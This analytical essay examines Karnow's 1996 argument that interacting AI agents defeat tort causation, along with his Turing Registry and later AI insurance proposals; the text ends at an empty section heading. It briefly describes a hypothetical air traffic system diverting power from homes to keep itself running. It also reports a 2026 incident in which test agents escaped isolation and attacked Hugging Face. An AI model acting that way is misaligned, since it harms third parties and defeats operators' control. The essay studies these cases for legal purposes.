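# Curtis Karnow's argument that distributed, unpredictable AI defeats tort causation

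## What tort law asks about causes, and the software Karnow expected

Tort law lets an injured person claim money from whoever wrongfully caused the injury. In *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences*, the American lawyer Curtis Karnow (1996) argued that such claims would fail when the harm came from large, shifting groups of programs that act on their own judgment across many people's machines, in ways nobody could have predicted. The harm would have many causes, he argued, but a judge could not sensibly single out any of them as the responsible one, as a tort claim requires. In place of the lawsuit he proposed a scheme of certification and compensation called the Turing Registry.

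Karnow was then a partner in a San Francisco firm that practiced intellectual property and computer law, and had earlier been a federal prosecutor. He summarized the argument on August 5, 1995 at DEF CON, a hackers' convention in Las Vegas. Phrack's *DEFCon Information* (1995) had announced a talk on legal responsibility for "smart" software that people trust to do the right thing. He later became a judge. Robohub's *We Robot* (2013), which includes the program for a robotics law conference at Stanford, lists "Judge Curtis Karnow" as presenting a paper on tort theory and machine learning, a forerunner of the book chapter he published in 2016. By October 2025 he had retired from the San Francisco Superior Court, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *Lianne Dumas appointed to San Francisco Superior Court* (2025).

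### Cause in fact and proximate cause

Negligence is the most familiar tort. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a plaintiff must ordinarily prove four elements. A pedestrian hit by a driver who was looking at a phone, for example, must prove that the driver owed the pedestrian a duty of reasonable care, that the driver breached it by looking away, that the pedestrian suffered an injury the law recognizes, and that the breach caused the injury. Karnow's argument concerns only the last element, causation, which has two parts.

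A cause in fact is an event without which the injury would not have happened. If a driver was using a phone but the brakes had failed and the car would have struck the pedestrian anyway, the phone was not a cause in fact. The plaintiff has to show that the causal link is more likely than not. Under the decisions collected in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), a model jury instruction, the judge must find for the defendant if the odds are even. California courts ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. This test usually gives the same result, but it also covers cases where several forces act at once and each alone would have been enough to cause the harm. A 2017 decision extended it to harms with more than two causes, where a combination of only some of them would have been enough. That extension could matter a good deal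 for software with many interacting parts.

Under strict liability, someone hurt by a defective product need not show that the seller was careless, but must still show that the defect both actually and proximately caused the injury, according to the Congressional Research Service. A plaintiff therefore cannot avoid Karnow's problem just by suing over a defective product instead of careless conduct.

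The word "proximately" refers to the second part, proximate cause, also called legal cause. Every event has too many causes in fact for courts to impose liability for all of them. They run "back to the dawn of humanity", in a phrase from the California Supreme Court that the state's Judicial Council quotes. Courts therefore select, on grounds of policy, the cause in fact that carries liability, and this is the proximate cause.

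Karnow uses two factory fires to explain how people select a cause. In the first, someone lights a match and the factory burns down. People readily name the match, and the person who lit it, as the cause. The second factory tests matches, and over the years its workers have lit billions of them in a fireproof room full of inert gas. One day oxygen leaks in, a worker lights the next match, and the factory explodes. Both fires involve a match and oxygen, but most people would blame the second on the leak. A court could then hold the gas supplier responsible, or the architect, or officials who knew about the plant and did nothing. It could also decide that testing matches is so dangerous that the operator should pay for whatever happens. Karnow argues that the choice depends on which conduct the court wants to discourage, not on the physics of the fire.

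Courts make the choice mainly by asking about reasonable foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position should have expected this type of harm. What the defendant actually expected doesn't matter. If an earthquake is foreseeable, the architect may be liable for a house it destroys. What counts as foreseeable also changes over time. Karnow points out that bars were once not liable for harm caused by drunk customers they watched drive away, and landlords were once not liable for rapes on their premises, but both may be liable now. In 1996 he thought it foreseeable "to some, but not all" that software from the internet might carry a virus. These changes pose a problem for his own argument, because reasonable developers may come to expect a kind of failure that surprised everyone when it first happened.

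Foreseeability also decides whether a defendant is liable when another event comes between the defendant's act and the injury. Suppose a contractor lays a weak foundation, an earthquake shakes the building, and a loose brick kills a passer-by. If the court thinks the earthquake was foreseeable, the contractor is liable. If not, the earthquake is a superseding cause, a later event so unforeseeable that it frees the earlier wrongdoer from liability. Karnow regards the term as a label for a conclusion the court has already reached, which seems right.

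In California, a defendant who claims a superseding cause has to prove it. Where the later event is another person's misconduct, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025) requires the defendant to prove that the misconduct was highly unusual, that the defendant had no reason to expect it, and that it led to a different kind of harm than could be expected from the defendant's own conduct. Under one of the decisions cited with the instruction, only the "general character" of the event or harm has to be foreseeable, not the precise way it came about. If courts treated a program's decision like another person's misconduct, a developer who claimed that the decision was unforeseeable would have to prove it, and showing that the exact failure was unforeseeable would not be enough.

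### When nobody can say who did it

Two California cases look at first like exceptions to the rule that a plaintiff must prove a cause in fact. In November 1945 Charles Summers went quail hunting with two other men. A bird rose between him and them, and both men fired toward him from 75 yards away. One pellet hit his eye and another his lip. The eye injury accounted for most of the damages, but the trial court could not tell which man's gun had fired that pellet. Each man was equally likely to have fired it, so Summers would ordinarily have lost against both. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), the Supreme Court of California held that because both men had been negligent toward him, the burden of proof shifted to them, "each to absolve himself if he can". Neither could, and each was liable for all the damages.

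The Supreme Court of California took the idea further in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell alleged that DES, a synthetic hormone her mother took to prevent miscarriage, had given her a malignant tumor. About 200 companies had made the drug from an identical formula, and she could not tell which had made her mother's. Her appeal involved five of them. The majority thought it unfair to apply the hunters' rule unchanged with so many possible makers, so it measured each company's likely responsibility by its sales. If a plaintiff sues the makers of a substantial share of the drug, each is liable for a percentage of the damages equal to its market share, unless it proves that it could not have supplied the dose. A maker with 30 percent of the market would owe $300,000 of a $1 million award. One company had already left the case by showing that it made no DES until after Sindell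 was born.

Karnow reads both decisions as shifting the burden of proof without removing the requirement of a cause in fact. As doctrine this is correct, since a defendant who disproves causation still wins. In practice, shifting the burden can differ little from removing the requirement. Justice Richardson, dissenting in *Sindell*, objected that the shift guarantees victory to the plaintiffs, because the companies are no more able to disprove causation than the plaintiffs are to prove it. He appears to have been right about companies that cannot rule themselves out by showing, for example, that they entered the market too late to have caused the injury.

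Karnow also explains the shift in *Summers* by saying that the defendants were thought to be in a better position to know what had happened. The Supreme Court of California had declined to require this in 1980, observing that the two hunters were no better able than their victim to say whose shot had struck him. So the fact that nobody, including its makers, can see inside a piece of software would not by itself keep a plaintiff from using the rule. A bigger obstacle is the need for a definite group of suspects. There were two hunters, and the DES makers all sold the same drug. Karnow cites decisions that refused to apply either rule to asbestos manufacturers, one because asbestos products are not interchangeable. Programs by different authors are surely even less interchangeable.

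### Software that courts could handle

Karnow thought that only some kinds of software defeat tort law. Word processors and accounting programs act on direct command. He placed expert systems and trained neural networks together in a class above them. Expert systems apply recorded human expertise to a narrow task, often as a set of explicit rules. Neural networks are webs of simple units joined by weighted connections. During training, people show a network examples with the right answers, such as pictures of healthy and diseased organs, and the weights adjust until the outputs are right often enough. The weights then stay fixed while the network processes new cases. When Karnow wrote, neural networks were already being used to underwrite mortgage insurance and process sonar signals.

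Karnow conceded that the operator of a neural network usually does not know what its weights mean. He did not think this mattered, because the operator knows the system's purpose and limits. If someone uses a program for diagnosing car engines to diagnose a patient, they have misused it, and it is clear whom to sue. When a neural network does damage, Karnow wrote, it is "not difficult to trace back causal vectors" to the program, its trainers or its users. These systems were legally easy because they had a narrow purpose and carefully prepared data.

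### Creative programs and pathological decisions

The programs that worried Karnow had no such fixed purpose. He modeled them on the analogy-making programs written by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's group at Indiana University. No central part directs the rest. Many small fragments of code run in parallel, each making minor, partly random choices about which features of the data to use. Early choices suggest a context, which affects what counts as relevant, and new data can displace that context. This repeats until the program settles on the interpretation that fits best. Over repeated runs, most answers are sensible, but occasionally one is bizarre. Hofstadter thought this was unavoidable because a program that could never follow a crazy path would also be unable to follow an insightful one.

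Karnow took from this the idea of a pathological decision, a harmful and unpredictable choice that results from a program's design rather than from a bug. A program might settle on the wrong context and disregard data that does not fit it, or drop a good analogy because of one odd reading. Karnow considered such decisions "entirely assured" over the long run, though nobody could know their nature or timing in advance. The evidence for this certainty is slight. Hofstadter's programs worked on a small scale, and their strange answers hurt nobody. Karnow extrapolated that commercial software would descend from them and behave strangely in damaging ways, and he presented this as a forecast.

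He had firmer support for a second source of surprise, which affects all software: nobody can test it completely. The illustration comes from Lauren Wiener's book *Digital Woes* (1993). Take a very simple program with 20 commands, which a user may call in any order and repeat at will. There are 20 possible sequences of one command, 20 × 20 = 400 of two, and 8,000 of three. For sequences of ten commands the number is

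20^10 = 10,240,000,000,000,

or about 10.24 trillion. At one test a second, running them all would take over 300,000 years, and a programmer who fixed a bug along the way might have to start again. Faster machines help less than one might hope. A million tests a second would bring the job down to about four months, but sequences of twenty commands would then take more than three trillion years.

Engineers also cannot test software on a sample of cases and assume that nearby cases will behave alike, as they can with a steel beam under a gradually increasing load. Software fails on particular combinations of events. In the summer of 1991, a change to three lines of code in a telecommunications program cut off telephone service in California and much of the East Coast. Still, the arithmetic proves only that some failures will escape testing. It does not show that those failures are of an unforeseeable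 *type*, which is what matters for the legal test.

### Agents on other people's machines

Karnow's third ingredient was the agent, which in current usage is a program that acts for a user without step-by-step instructions. As Karnow used the term in 1996, an agent also runs on other people's machines and works with other agents it finds there. He described one that detects a user's calls to the 213 area code, finds a trip in the calendar for the following Friday, and books a flight and perhaps a hotel room without being asked. Sun Microsystems' new programming language, Java, already let small programs travel across the internet and run on whatever computer received them. The sender of an agent would often not know where it was running or what it would encounter.

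Karnow compared agents to viruses, since both are small programs that take control of a foreign machine. He also drew on Bernardo Huberman, a researcher at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory, whose theory of distributed computation dealt with programs that choose for themselves how to obtain computing resources. Huberman predicted that, without global controls (fixed limits on what the whole system of agents may do), such a system would evolve in ways independent of its creator's intent, and that even simple cases could turn chaotic. His prediction supports Karnow better than the analogy programs do, because it attributes the unpredictability to the interaction among programs, each of which could be working as its author intended.

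The last ingredient was polymorphism, which means that a program's code or data keep changing as it runs, so that it has no fixed identity. Karnow expected agents to mutate until their owners might no longer recognize them, but he also thought the point applied to existing software. What a user calls a program depends on dozens of shared files. In 1995, the installer for Microsoft's internet package quietly renamed a file called WINSOCK.DLL on Windows computers and put Microsoft's own version in its place. Competitors' programs that relied on the old file stopped working, even though nobody had changed those programs. Since computers also store data and instructions in the same binary form, Karnow concluded that "all programs should be thought of as polymorphic" and that a program's lasting identity is a convenient fiction, like that of a corporation.

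If every program is polymorphic, so are the word processors and expert systems that Karnow thought courts could deal with, so polymorphism alone cannot be the obstacle. The difficulty must depend on how quickly a program's parts change and whether anyone keeps a record of which ones were running at the time of the injury.

Karnow expected useful decision-making programs of this kind within about a decade, and imagined a system of them, called Alef, running air traffic control. As he predicted, today's AI agents act on broad instructions, use other programs and sometimes work in teams. But he expected the programs themselves to travel between sites, while today's agents mostly send requests to other sites. They also run on trained neural networks, which Karnow had classed among the systems that posed no difficulty for courts because they had a narrow purpose, which a general-purpose agent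 lacks.

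## The 1996 argument that harm from interacting programs has no legal cause

### Alef

Karnow developed his argument around Alef, an imaginary air traffic control system. Alef would guide aircraft through a region's airspace and in and out of its airports, and in an emergency it could take over a plane's controls to prevent a collision. Nothing like it existed, and he called his outline speculative.

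Alef would consist of many modules, most of them made up of smaller ones. Some would take in radar signals, pilots' voices and readings from airport ground sensors. Others would search databases at hundreds of sites for flight regulations, the weather, and each aircraft's speed, fuel and position. Alef would have rules of thumb about how far apart to keep different types of aircraft, and basic assumptions, for example that two airplanes cannot occupy the same space. It would also have goals that might conflict, since a route that spares a neighborhood from noise can burn more fuel. One module would secure electric power and communications for Alef. Another would write new subroutines, which could change what other agents did.

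Alef's agents would come from many sources. Aircraft and radar manufacturers would supply some, pilots would program others for their own planes, and staff at control towers, air traffic control centers and weather stations would write more. Some agents would also write new ones. The agents would run on aircraft, airport vehicles and satellites as well as on the ground, and they would keep joining and leaving the system. Alef might route an arriving jet differently on Monday and Tuesday, even if the situation looked the same to a person. Karnow thought that forcing it to choose the same route each time would defeat its purpose.

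Karnow said nobody could forecast exactly how Alef would fail, but he gave examples. In one, a plane suddenly loses altitude in a near collision, and Alef, working by analogy with earlier cases, treats the descent as a sign of fuel trouble. In another, proximity warnings go off long before a crash is imminent, so Alef starts to discount them and routes traffic too close to obstructions. In a third, it diverts electricity from nearby homes to keep itself running. In a fourth, it assumes a pilot has information the pilot lacks, and the plane runs out of fuel. Karnow thought the trouble would more often start at a lower level, where agents compete for memory or computing time. Alef might then briefly drop contact with an aircraft at a critical moment.

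These mistakes are strange, but most of the accidents they lead to are ordinary. Anyone designing an air traffic control system would foresee that a plane might hit something.

### Why no person would be liable

The first half of the argument concerns the people who write, install or run the agents. It goes roughly as follows:

1. People are liable only for reasonably foreseeable types of harm. It is not enough to expect that complex software will do some damage or other.
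2. A system like Alef will make pathological decisions that nobody can predict.
3. Alef's specific misjudgments are therefore not reasonably foreseeable.
4. An unforeseeable misjudgment that comes between a person's act and an injury is a superseding cause.
5. Courts should therefore treat Alef's misjudgments like unexpected fog or storms, and hold nobody liable for them.

The third step does not follow from the first two, because the first is about types of harm and the third is about particular decisions. An engineer may not predict that Alef will mistake a near collision for a fuel problem, but still expect that its mistakes will sometimes make planes collide. Karnow admits that foreseeability is a matter of degree and varies from court to court, so whether a harm counts as foreseeable depends largely on how broadly a court describes it. Later critics took up this question.

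He supports the step with an example from 1995. A disk controller that worked well in most circumstances sometimes corrupted data under new operating systems such as IBM's OS/2 Warp. Karnow argued that no reasonable person would have predicted the cause of the failure, so there was no basis for blaming either the controller's maker or IBM. But according to a report he quotes in a footnote, the flaw in the controller chip was discovered in 1994 and corrected by a software patch, which the latest version of OS/2 disabled. The example is therefore a poor one, because somebody in the industry knew that the chip could corrupt data, and a court might well have found the harm foreseeable.

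Karnow also compares Alef to a human agent who does something unforeseeably destructive, and cites a 1987 decision that McDonald's was not liable for a mass murder at one of its restaurants. But Alef is more like an employee than like the killer, who was an outsider, because it would be doing a job that someone had given it. Karnow mentions elsewhere in the article that employers can be liable for what their employees do.

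His last reason is about policy. It makes sense to impose liability on people who can prevent future injuries, and he thinks nobody could prevent those caused by Alef without banning intelligent agents altogether. This argument depends on his case against global controls, discussed below.

### Why no program would be liable

If no person is liable, a court might be tempted to blame the system itself. Karnow thought that this would fail too:

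1. The law does not recognize programs as legal entities that can defend themselves in court or pay damages.
2. Even if it did, a court would have to pick out the agents whose part in the injury was substantial enough for liability.
3. The active agents, and the data they work on, change from moment to moment. An agent may be central to what the system is doing, then part of the background, then gone.
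4. No agent therefore keeps a stable enough identity and role for a court to single it out on grounds of policy.
5. So no agent is the proximate cause, even though many are causes in fact.

A legislature could change the first of these, and Karnow had already suggested how in a 1994 article that outlined a framework for treating "electronic personalities" as legal entities. In a 1996 footnote he added that the framework did not solve the problem of distributed agency. This seems right, because even if a plaintiff could sue each of Alef's agents, the court would still have to decide which of them to hold responsible.

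Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2019), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, describe Karnow as advocating an electronic personality for autonomous robots, so that the legal system can hold them directly liable in tort. But by 1996 he did not think legal personality solved the problem of harm done by groups of programs, whatever he thought about single robots.

A legislature might instead make Alef as a whole one legal person. Corporations are legal persons, and courts can hold them liable even though their employees change. Karnow would presumably reply that a corporation has a definite list of employees, while nobody could say where Alef stops and the other systems on the network begin. Someone would also have to provide Alef with money to pay its victims, and that money would matter more to compensating them than Alef's legal personality.

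### Choosing among the causes

Karnow sometimes stated his conclusion more strongly than his argument supports. He wrote that distributed AI would "eviscerate the very idea of cause and effect," but he accepted that Alef's agents would be causes in fact of the injuries. He had to accept this, because the Turing Registry would pay only when a certified agent was a cause in fact. He argued that a court would have no basis for choosing among these causes.

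Courts can assign liability even when a harm has several causes. Karnow describes a drowning in which the victim could not swim, one person failed to supervise the children, another failed to call for help, and someone else kicked the victim into the water. He notes that any or all of these people may be liable, even though no single cause would have led to the drowning alone. The drowning is an easier case than Alef because a court can examine the conduct of the few people involved one by one.

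A court could also hold liable whoever deployed the agents. Alef's agents might last only seconds, but an aviation authority that decided to install Alef would still exist when the lawsuit began, and its decision would be a cause in fact of the accident. Karnow's own account of proximate cause allows for this, since one option in his example of the match-testing factory was to treat the business as so dangerous that its operator pays for any damage. The changing mix of agents therefore prevents liability only if the people behind them are already excused under the first half of the argument.

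The argument also depends on the agents having many independent owners. In a footnote, Karnow says tort law fails because these groups of programs have different origins and are not the work of one person or company at one location. If one company owns all the agents, a court does not have to choose among them, because the defendant is the same for each.

Something close to this happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and about 700 that joined the attack. The outside investigators were able to reconstruct much of what happened, and OpenAI did its own reconstruction. As Karnow predicted, the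 agents interacted in large numbers and in ways their operator had not intended, but a plaintiff could easily find out who had launched them.

Alef would be a harder case, because a manufacturer's agent and a pilot's agent might each work well alone but interact badly. Even then, somebody would presumably decide which agents to let in.

### Limits on what the agents may do

Karnow concedes that people could fix each of the failures he imagined with global controls, such as instructing Alef never to depart from the assigned distances between aircraft or never to change its own access to electricity. But he thinks these controls would not solve the problem, because people would learn which ones they needed only after something had gone wrong. Adding more controls would also make Alef less able to find answers that nobody had worked out in advance, which was what people wanted it for.

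The first reason is only partly convincing. Some problems would come as a surprise, but people can know before any accident that aircraft must keep a minimum distance apart, and Karnow mentions that federal regulations already required this.

As for the second, he grants that controls are a matter of degree, so an operator could impose some of them and keep much of the benefit. In an example from his own article, Java's designers restricted what its traveling programs could do on the computers that received them. Karnow classes this as a global control, yet he expected Java to become the standard. The restrictions had not made Java useless, though they were imperfect, and by February 1996 the press was reporting security flaws.

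Running Alef without a particular control is also a decision that somebody makes, and an injured passenger could claim that this decision was negligent. According to the legal scholar Bryan Casey (2019), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, a plaintiff who makes such a claim has to show that the missing precaution would have done more to reduce accidents than it cost. Suppose that a fixed minimum distance between aircraft would cost $2 million a year in delays, and would remove a 1 percent yearly chance of a collision that does $500 million in damage. The expected benefit is

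0.01 × $500 million = $5 million a year,

so leaving out the control looks negligent. If the delays cost $20 million a year, leaving it out would look reasonable.

Seen this way, Karnow's claim that controls would ruin the system is a claim about how much they would impair it. He may be right about some controls, but a court would have to consider each one separately, and he does not explain why it couldn't. The claim also has little bearing on his point about foreseeability. If the operator leaves out a minimum distance between planes and two collide, the collision is the type of harm that distance would have guarded against.

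Near the end of the article, Karnow advises users and site operators to screen agents carefully, as drivers need to take care on the road. But drivers who fail to take care are negligent, and it is hard to see why an operator who let in agents without screening them would not be negligent too.

### Inferring negligence from the accident

An injured passenger might still not know what went wrong inside Alef. Casey argues that tort law has long had a way of dealing with this. Under the doctrine of res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself," a court can infer negligence from the accident alone. The name comes from an English case of 1863, in which a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse and injured a pedestrian. The pedestrian had no direct evidence of what anyone inside had done wrong, but the judge held that in some cases the accident itself is evidence of negligence.

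A similar rule applies to defective products. The plaintiff has to show that the incident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and was not due solely to other causes.

Casey points out that courts have already accepted this kind of inference about software. One lawsuit against Toyota concerned a Camry that allegedly kept accelerating while its driver pressed the brake. The plaintiff could not identify a precise defect in the software or point to physical evidence that a defect had opened the throttle. Toyota asked a federal court in California to rule in its favor without a trial, arguing that the driver must have pressed the wrong pedal. The court refused in 2013 because a jury could reasonably believe the driver's testimony and the expert evidence supporting it.

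Accidents involving self-driving cars may be easier to investigate than those involving the Camry, because self-driving cars record what their sensors detect. Investigators can often work out who was at fault from how the vehicles moved, without reading any code. California received reports of at least 120 accidents involving automated vehicles between January 2014 and September 2018, and in 86 of them the vehicle was driving itself. According to Casey, the authorities settled who was to blame in every case, and he found no report that any had gone to trial.

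This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the automated vehicle was at fault in only two of the 86 accidents. Finding fault is easy when a human driver runs into the back of a self-driving car that has stopped at a light, and such cases reveal little about how courts would handle an unexplained software failure. Casey also acknowledges that nobody had yet formally applied res ipsa loquitur to an automated vehicle.

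For the unexplained failures, Casey relies on the doctrine itself. If a self-driving car hits a cyclist and the cause is unknown, he would let the cyclist bring a claim against the manufacturer based on the accident alone, unless there was evidence that the cyclist was solely to blame. The manufacturer could then produce evidence to clear itself. If it had none, a jury could hold it liable.

This is a good answer to the claim that plaintiffs must find the faulty line of code, but Karnow's objection goes further. He thought that pathological decisions were part of what made these programs useful and would happen however careful everyone was. If so, an accident caused by Alef would not be of a kind that ordinarily results from negligence, and a court could not infer negligence from the accident alone. The passenger would probably do better to argue that the operator should have imposed a particular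 control.

The inference is even harder to draw when several parties share control. One business ran the warehouse, and Toyota was answerable for the whole car, but with several defendants a court might be confident that somebody had been careless and still not know who. Casey notes that another legal scholar, Ryan Calo, had raised possible complications over whether a defendant has "exclusive control" of a robot, which the doctrine traditionally requires.

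Karnow himself describes a version of the doctrine in which defendants who together control everything that could have caused the injury must prove that they were not to blame. The passenger could use this version if five companies had written and operated all of Alef's agents, and each company would have a strong incentive to produce its records. It would be much less useful if some of the agents came from untraceable pilots, because someone who was not in court might have caused the injury, though good records could rule out many of these pilots.

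## The Turing Registry and later schemes for insuring AI

Karnow proposed replacing lawsuits with a Turing Registry, a name he took from William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*. The registry would inspect agents before deployment, collect premiums from their developers, and pay for the damage.

### How the Registry would work

Suppose a developer writes an agent that learns its owner's travel habits and deals with the agents of airlines and hotels. The developer submits it to the Registry, which assesses how likely the agent is to interact with programs outside the travel business, whether it contains a virus, how quickly it cancels itself after entering another network, and what it can decide without supervision.

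The premium rises with the agent's reactivity, its creativity and the range of contexts it can handle. Karnow sums these up as intelligence and assumes that more intelligence means more risk. That assumption is crude on its own, because a simple program with access to a reactor could do more harm than a more intelligent one that can only book rooms, but Karnow would also set high premiums for agents able to reach power grids or nuclear plants.

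Once the developer has paid, the Registry inserts an encrypted certificate into the agent. In Karnow's example, United Airlines and Hilton admit only agents that carry one. No law requires certification, but developers would have to buy it because a travel agent that no airline admits has little value.

Eventually the agent causes damage, perhaps by scrambling United's database, rerouting aircraft to suit one traveler, or blocking out five floors of a hotel at Christmas "just to play it safe". The Registry pays if a certified agent was a cause in fact of the damage, with no further test. It would also pay if Alef flew an aircraft into a mountain, without investigating which of Alef's agents was responsible.

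### Why ordinary insurance would not do

Liability insurance pays when the policyholder is liable to someone else. If nobody is liable for what Alef does, the insurer owes nothing, so Karnow was right that liability insurance could not fill the gap he described.

Karnow's case against first-party insurance, which covers the policyholder's own losses, is weaker. A hotel with such a policy would not need to show that anyone had committed a tort. He objected that even the broadest policies exclude some causes of loss. When an excluded cause and a covered one combine, the hotel and its insurer have to argue about which was the proximate cause. But an insurer could avoid that dispute by selling a policy without exclusions that involve software.

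Karnow also counted workers' compensation among the schemes that rest on tort law, although the California statute he quotes provides for it "irrespective of negligence". The scheme looks more like a precedent for the Registry, since it pays for injuries that arise from work whether or not anyone was careless.

The Registry would have to decide which effects of an agent's mistake to cover. A mistake might corrupt data, cause a collision, black out a neighborhood, or depress the share price of a company that makes radar parts, and the agent could be a cause in fact of all of these. Karnow suggested that the Registry's contracts might cover only the immediate effects. But deciding which effects are too remote to pay for is a large part of what courts do when they look for a proximate cause. A contract could improve on this by setting the limit more clearly and in advance, but its drafters would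 still have to decide where to set it.

### The problems Karnow admitted

Karnow did not expect the Registry to end litigation. Host sites might sue over what it covered, and programmers who were refused certification might claim an illegal restraint of trade. The victim of an agent built to do damage could still sue whoever wrote it. He thought most coverage disputes would be ordinary contract cases, which courts could decide without untangling the behavior of many agents.

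Karnow was less sure about victims outside the network. If Alef takes electricity from nearby homes, the residents have not admitted any agent and may have no claim on the Registry. He expected this gap to shrink as systems such as the power grid joined the network and began admitting certified agents. That would probably help the power company more than its customers, particularly if the Registry paid only for immediate effects.

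The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face exposes another gap in the Registry scheme. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how OpenAI's agents first escaped their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. The Registry relies on agents presenting a certificate to gain access, and an agent that can break in doesn't need one. If OpenAI had registered the agents, the Registry could have paid Hugging Face without much inquiry, because the agents were plainly a cause in fact. But a developer has little reason to pay premiums on agents it doesn't plan to release.

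Karnow gave most attention to identifying polymorphic agents, which keep changing after they are certified. He compared certifying such a program to nailing Jell-O to a wall. His solution was for the Registry to certify only programs that attach an authenticating code to everything they send, and for host sites to reject any message without the code. He took the idea from viruses that mutate enough to evade the immune system but keep part of their genetic sequence unchanged.

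Tagging would let a host recognize certified traffic, but it would not keep an agent's rating up to date. An agent that has rewritten itself since its inspection may carry a valid tag and pose a risk that the Registry never priced, so the Registry would have to keep inspecting it.

### Rating an agent nobody can predict

Karnow accepted that testing agents would be difficult, but the Registry would need to estimate only the odds of dangerous behavior over the long run. He wrote that success at this would be "not inconsistent" with the difficulty of predicting specific behavior. He was right, since a fire insurer can estimate how many houses will burn next year without knowing which ones.

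This answer undermines the argument that made the Registry seem necessary. Tort law does not need specific predictions either, only a foreseeable type of harm. If the Registry charges extra for an agent that can reach the power grid, its staff presumably have blackouts in mind, and a plaintiff could use their records to argue that a blackout was foreseeable.

Karnow could reply that a premium might be just a dollar figure calculated from past losses, with no description of any harm. This might work once the Registry had a long record, but at the start it would have none and would have to analyze how agents fail.

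Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, argues that insurers can price a new risk without such a record. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, recommends deliberately attacking live AI systems to find their weaknesses. The article's best precedent is nuclear power. Insurers had very little data but estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor years, which proved to be the right order of magnitude. The latest government report at the time had estimated one per 20,000. This is good evidence that the Registry could have set reasonable premiums. But the more its tests revealed about how agents fail, the harder it would be for a developer to call those failures unforeseeable.

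The victim could still lose a lawsuit. Carmakers can predict roughly how many people will die in their cars, but that doesn't mean negligence caused every crash. Even careful developers would cause some injuries, and a fund that paid for those could be worth having. But that justification differs from Karnow's, and it would apply just as well to a simple program made by one company.

A similar difficulty arises with causation. To decide whether a certified agent was a cause in fact, the Registry has to find out which agents were active and what they did. If host sites kept the tagged messages, they would have much of this information, and a court could use it too. Karnow argues that agents' identities are too unstable for a court to single one out, yet he describes the tag as a "unique digital thumbprint". He could fairly answer that a list of participants does not settle which of them should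 pay, and that the Registry avoids this choice by paying for them all.

Karnow also moves rather quickly from saying that an agent was "involved" to saying that it was a cause in fact. An agent might exchange messages with a hotel's computer minutes before the computer fails for some other reason. The Registry would have to work out whether the failure would have happened without the agent. It could skip this step and pay whenever a certified agent was present, but then premiums would have to cover accidents the agents did not cause.

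### When many agents fail together

Even an accurate rating would not be enough if agents tended to fail at the same time. Take an invented example in which the Registry insures 10,000 agents, and each has a 0.1 percent chance per year of causing a $50,000 loss. The pure premium, which covers expected losses and leaves out expenses and profit, is

0.001 × $50,000 = $50 per agent,

or $500,000 in all. That pays for ten failures, the average number in a year. If the agents fail independently, there will be more than twenty failures less than once in 500 years, so a fund of $1 million would nearly always be enough.

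Now suppose that the agents all depend on the same piece of software, and that there is a 0.1 percent chance per year of a fault that makes all of them fail together. The average loss is still $500,000 a year, and the pure premium is still $50. But when the fault occurs, the Registry owes

10,000 × $50,000 = $500 million,

which is a thousand years of premiums. Karnow suggested that the Registry might limit its payment per event. With a limit of $10 million, each victim would receive $1,000, or 2 percent of the loss.

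Today's agents are closer to the second case than the first, because so many run on a few companies' models. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They regard this reliance on a few companies as the clearest new problem for insurers, and found no public product that covers losses spreading across many policyholders at once.

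CSIS proposes a layered scheme like the one for American nuclear power. Each company would insure itself up to a limit, an industry fund would pay for larger losses, and the federal government would be the backstop for both. An industry group has suggested a first layer of roughly $500 million and a fund in the low tens of billions. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout 2024) proposes that the government insure AI developers directly. Developers would have to join and pay fees based on risk, which the government would estimate by surveying experts, including the developers.

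### Funds and compulsory insurance

In *Insuring AI*, the legal scholar Anat Lior (2022) discusses six existing proposals, starting with the Turing Registry. Another is the European Parliament's 2017 recommendation to consider compulsory insurance for certain categories of robots, along with a compensation fund. Faure and Li (2022) report that the Parliament later called for compulsory liability insurance for some operators of AI, but that none of the European proposals on AI liability had official status when they wrote. The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in September 2022 and withdrew it in 2025.

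Lior thinks a new insurance scheme just for AI would be impractical. Regulators and insurers lack the knowledge and the time to create one, she argues, and existing insurance already covers most of the activities that AI will take over. She prefers the approach Britain took in 2018, when it passed a law extending ordinary motor insurance to self-driving cars. Her objection counts against the Registry, which would have had to learn to rate agents from scratch. Her point about existing insurance also applies fairly well to Karnow's travel agent, since a human who booked five floors of a hotel by mistake might already have professional liability cover. It is harder to apply to Alef, because no single person or business ever did Alef's job.

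Lior also keeps the liability rules that Karnow wanted to do without. Businesses buy liability insurance because they expect to be sued, and she thinks strict liability would give them the best reason to buy it. Her plan to extend no-fault accident schemes to AI is closer to the Registry. Logue sketches another scheme closer to the Registry in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, a federal statute modeled on workers' compensation. Unlike the Registry, the statute would entirely replace state tort claims for the harms it covered.

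In a February 2026 paper, *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Mark Geistfeld warns that broad strict liability could leave the public worse off. Many scholars favor it because they expect the opacity of AI to make negligence and defects too hard to prove, but Geistfeld argues that they overlook the cost of insuring people twice. Suppose a self-driving car injures a pedestrian, whose health insurance pays the $40,000 hospital bill. If the manufacturer is strictly liable, its insurer has to cover the same injury, and the cost goes into the price of the car. Consumers then pay for both policies, which is worthwhile only if the added liability makes cars safe enough to justify the extra expense.

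The Registry would also face this problem, because it would pay without proof of fault. It could reduce the duplication by paying only for losses that victims' own policies did not cover. The objection is also weaker for damaged business records than for injuries, because a hotel is less likely than a patient to have insurance that clearly applies.

### The market in 2025 and 2026

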